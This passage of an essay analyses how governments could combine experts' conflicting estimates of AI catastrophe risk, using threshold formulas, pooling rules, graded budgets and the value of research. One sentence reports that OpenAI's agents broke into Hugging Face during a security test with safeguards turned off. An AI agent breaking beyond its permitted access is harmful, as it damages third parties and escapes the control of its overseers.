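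Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, would like to defer to a pooled estimate but can't find one he trusts. On Metaculus, one question put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 0.3%, while a related series implied a 12% chance that more than 95% of people would die by then. The two could differ because some people might survive such a disaster, but this gap is very wide. He falls back on his own estimate of 50% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. If an official did the same, the decision would depend on one person's estimate.

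### Measures that are worth taking anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works well for measures that also help with other problems. If a measure has other benefits worth B, the threshold falls from C / (rL) to

p ≥ (C − B) / (rL).

The earlier measure costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk of losing 1,000, so its threshold is 1%. If it also had other benefits worth 0.9, the threshold would fall to 0.1%, which six of the seven advisers' estimates meet. If those benefits were worth 1 or more, the measure would pass whatever the risk of AI catastrophe, and nobody would need to pool the estimates.

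Pandemic preparedness may be such a measure. In a follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 report that warned that a pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. They think governments invest far too little in protection against risks that AI amplifies, including cyberattacks. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also favours examining specific dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. The essay blames a poorly secured test environment and safeguards that OpenAI had deliberately turned off. Fixing those faults doesn't require an estimate of the risk of extinction.

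However, this approach can't justify a measure whose main benefit is preventing catastrophe, such as a long halt to training. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks whether policies should also help if the risk is high. A government that took only the measures everyone could support would be doing what makes sense when the risk is low, and it would be badly unprepared if the adviser who says 60% were right.

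### Disagreement about whether the measure works

So far, the advisers have disagreed about the risk but agreed on r, the share of it that the measure removes. In practice, they would often disagree about both. Suppose one adviser puts the risk at 60% and thinks the measure would remove 1% of it, while another puts the risk at 1% and thinks the measure would remove half of it:

| | Risk | Share removed | Reduction in percentage points |
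|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 60% | 1% | 0.6 |
| Second adviser | 1% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 30.5% | 25.5% | 0.55 |

The two advisers almost agree about how much the measure would achieve. But an analyst who pooled their estimates of risk and effectiveness separately, then multiplied 30.5% by 25.5%, would get a reduction of 7.8 percentage points, which is 14 times the mean of the advisers' own figures. With a loss of 1,000, the government would then pay up to 78 for the measure, although neither adviser thinks it is worth more than 6.

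The correct calculation averages the products:

mean of (p × r) = (mean of p × mean of r) + covariance of p and r.

The covariance is negative when people who see a higher risk think the measure would remove a smaller share of it. This seems likely for modest measures. Someone who thinks superhuman AI would be nearly impossible to control won't expect a testing requirement to reduce the risk much, while someone who sees the danger as an ordinary engineering problem might expect testing to remove half of it.

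For a halt to training, pooling risk and effectiveness separately could instead understate the reduction in risk. Suppose one adviser puts the risk at 10% and thinks a halt would cut it by half, while another puts it at 1% and thinks a halt would raise it by a fifth. Their estimated reductions are 5 and −0.2 percentage points, which average 2.4. Multiplying their average risk by their average effectiveness gives only about 0.8.

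Applied to the seven advisers, averaging the products can also reduce the gap between pooling rules. The shares in this table are invented to fit the pattern for modest measures:

| Risk | Share removed | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50% | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.05 |
| 0.4% | 40% | 0.16 |
| 3% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 25% | 4% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 1% | 0.6 |

The arithmetic mean of the reductions is 0.49 percentage points, the median is 0.6 and the geometric mean is 0.20. The largest of these averages is three times the smallest, whereas for the risk alone the arithmetic mean was almost eight times the geometric mean of odds. If the measure costs 1 and the loss is 1,000, it needs to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, so it passes under all three averages. At a cost of 3, it would pass under the mean and the median but fail under the geometric mean.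 The geometric mean also can't be used if any adviser thinks the measure would increase the risk, because a negative reduction has no logarithm.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons directly about reductions in the risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he doesn't know how worried to be. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure assumes a cut of 0.1 percentage points and a world of more than eight billion people. If a 1% risk were instead cut by 0.1% of its own size, the expected number of lives saved would be only about 80,000.

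Estimating how much a measure would reduce the risk doesn't avoid the dispute about how large the risk is either, because a measure can't remove more risk than exists. On the seven-adviser panel, the adviser who puts the risk at 0.01% would have to reject a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point as impossible. The adviser who puts it at 0.1% could accept that reduction only if the measure removed all of the risk, while the adviser who puts it at 60% could accept it if the measure removed just one part in 600.

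### What do the estimates assume about policy?

In the threshold formula, p must be the risk if the government does *not* take the measure. Many estimates are published without any stated assumption about this. Another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay uses an asteroid to illustrate the problem. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to divert it, which would lower the probability of extinction. It would be absurd to conclude from that low probability that they didn't need to divert it.

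A reader of an essay by the commentator Richard Hanania suspects that some low estimates of AI risk already assume that governments will ban or tightly regulate dangerous systems. For example, an adviser might put the risk at 20% without a certain law and 1% with it, and give the law an 80% chance of passing. Their overall estimate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%. A government that acts only if the risk is at least 5% would reject the law, partly because the adviser expected it to pass.

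To avoid this, a government could ask each adviser for two probabilities of catastrophe, one with the measure and one without it. The difference is the adviser's estimate of how much the measure lowers the risk, whatever the adviser thinks will happen in politics. The commenter who wrote about asteroids doubts that anyone can define a world without AI safety efforts, because companies need controllable products anyway. But the government only needs to compare its policy with and without one measure, and the companies' ordinary work can continue in both cases.

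Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, a government would still have to work out which measures to compare. Harford retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast total demand for computing power but had not seriously considered whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles.

### Reporting the share of the panel

Instead of pooling the estimates, an analyst can report how many people gave an estimate at or above the threshold. Alexander (2026) does this in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reporting that over half of the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. The percentiles Hanania gives for the same survey show that at least three-quarters put it at 1% or more.

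These shares show disagreement that a single number would hide, and they let readers with different thresholds use the same results. But somebody still has to decide how large a share is enough. Requiring a majority usually gives the same result as using the median, while a lower quota lets more cautious people decide. The shares also count everyone in the sample equally and leave out anyone the survey didn't reach.

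It may be better to ask panel members whether they would take the measure, since each person can then combine their own views of risk and effectiveness. Alexander reports that 72% of respondents in the same survey wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, well above the share who put the risk at 10% or more.

Voting on a measure can also give a different answer from voting separately on the claims behind it. Suppose a measure is worth taking only if the risk is serious and the measure works. One adviser accepts both claims, a second accepts only that the risk is serious, and a third accepts only that the measure works. Each claim has a majority, so the government would take the measure if it asked about the claims, but two of the three advisers would vote against the measure itself. Following the vote on the measure seems better here, since it reflects what each adviser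 thinks should happen.

### When the rules agree

A government could also apply several pooling rules and act with confidence only where they agree. For the seven advisers, the geometric mean of odds, the median and the arithmetic mean all meet a 1% threshold, but only some meet a 2% threshold.

An advantage of this approach is that some arguments turn out not to matter. One of Hanania's readers thinks that a 2% risk of extinction and a 17% risk call for very similar policies. That is right for measures with a threshold below 2%, so the government can adopt them without settling which rule to use for combining the estimates.

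The result depends on which rules are on the list. Adding the lowest estimate turns the agreement at 1% into a split. So would adding an extremized estimate measured from 50%. The weights matter too, because a table that varies only the rule takes equal votes for granted. These are the verdicts on the original panel and on the two panels that merge advisers who share a source:

| Panel | Threshold 1% | Threshold 2% | Threshold 5% |
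|---|---|---|---|
| All seven advisers | all pass | split | split |
| Three lowest count once | all pass | all pass | all pass |
| Three highest count once | split | split | split |

At a threshold of 1%, the rules agree unless the three most worried advisers share a source. The government therefore has to first settle whether they do, or else call a verdict robust only if it holds on all three panels, a standard that no verdict in the table meets.

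Agreement between the rules isn't independent evidence, because they all use the same estimates. If everyone on the panel had made the same mistake, the rules might agree closely on a wrong answer. When the rules disagree, the table gives no decision. A government that then does nothing is in effect following the lowest pooled estimate, so it needs to choose a default for such cases before it sees the results.

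### Scaling the response to the risk

A graded response softens the cutoff. Suppose that spending x on safety leaves a share e^(−x/10) of the risk, so that the first 10 units remove 63% of it and each further 10 units remove 63% of what is left. The total expected cost is

x + pL × e^(−x/10).

With L = 1,000, the cost is lowest when x = 10 × ln(100p), or zero if p is below 1%. For each rule, this gives:

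| Rule | Pooled estimate | Best budget |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 5.9 |
| Median | 3% | 11.0 |
| Mean without highest and lowest | 7.7% | 20.4 |
| Arithmetic mean | 14.1% | 26.4 |

The arithmetic mean is almost eight times the geometric mean of odds, but the budget based on it is only about 4.5 times as large, because each extra unit of spending achieves less than the one before. Overspending also loses less than underspending. If the government spends 26.4 and the right estimate was 1.8%, it loses about 12 compared with the best budget. If it spends 5.9 and the right estimate was 14.1%, it loses about 48. A government unsure which estimate is right would therefore do better to lean towards the larger budget.

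Averaging the budgets that each adviser would choose is itself a pooling rule, and it gives a lower figure than averaging their probabilities. The three least worried advisers would spend nothing, and the others would spend 11.0, 23.0, 32.2 and 40.9. The average is 15.3, which is the best budget for a risk of 4.6%. But if each adviser has a one-in-seven chance of being right, the budget with the lowest expected cost is 26.4.

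Not every measure can be scaled up or down. A government can double a research budget or test more models, but a halt that covers only half the leading companies may achieve much less than half of what a full halt would, because the others can carry on. Even the budget formula has a cutoff at 1%, below which the government spends nothing.

### Paying for research first

If the government can find out which advisers are right, it may not need to pool their current estimates for long. The value of finding out can be calculated for the two advisers who put the risk at 10% and 0.1%. The measure costs 1 and removes a twentieth of the risk of losing 1,000, so the threshold for adopting it is a 2% risk.

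If both advisers are equally likely to be right, the government should take the measure, for an expected gain of 0.0505 × 50 − 1, or about 1.5. Suppose a study could first show for certain which adviser is right. Half the time it would confirm the 10% estimate, and the measure would gain 4. Otherwise the government would skip the measure and gain nothing. The expected gain with the study is then 2.0, so the study is worth nearly half as much as the measure costs.

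A government that uses the geometric mean of odds, 1.04%, would reject the measure. Treating that figure as a weighted average implies about a 9.5% chance that the worried adviser is right, so the same study would be worth 0.095 × 4, or about 0.4. The two governments disagree about the measure, but both should pay 0.3 for the research. Research is therefore a good candidate for early agreement, although a government that gave the worried adviser no weight would see no value in it.

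A study that points to the correct adviser only three times in four is worth nothing to the first government. Even a result favouring the optimist would leave a 25% chance that the worried adviser is right and a mean of 2.6%, so the government would take the measure whatever the result. The study is worth about 0.07 to the second government, because a result favouring the worried adviser would change its decision.

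Research can help only if the advisers agree in advance on what would change their minds. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If that happened, the sceptic would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand and the worrier would raise theirs to 10.2%.

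The sceptic's numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, already gives an overall risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. If the sceptic keeps the original estimate and the 1% chance, the risk after an attack can be at most one in 10,000. Checking answers this way can expose mistakes before an attack happens.

The record so far is mixed. Hickman recalls that the pooled Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. New evidence arrived every week during that period. On AI, few participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament changed their minds, although they had months to argue and could earn money for persuading others. Later work by the organisers traced much of the disagreement to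 broad differences in worldview. The research proposal *Improving judgments of existential risk* had proposed new kinds of tournament in the hope of moving debates that stall because nobody can weigh the competing claims.

Data on smaller disasters may not help much either. titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that too few people have died because of AI to establish a trend. A trend based on present systems would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but it would be weak evidence about the future systems people are worried about.

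Waiting can also reduce the measure's benefit. If the danger is spread evenly over 75 years, waiting two years for a study loses less than 3% of that benefit. If most of the danger falls in the next five years, the delay could lose a large part of it. The advisers may also disagree about the timing, and those who expect the danger soonest have the most reason to refuse to wait.
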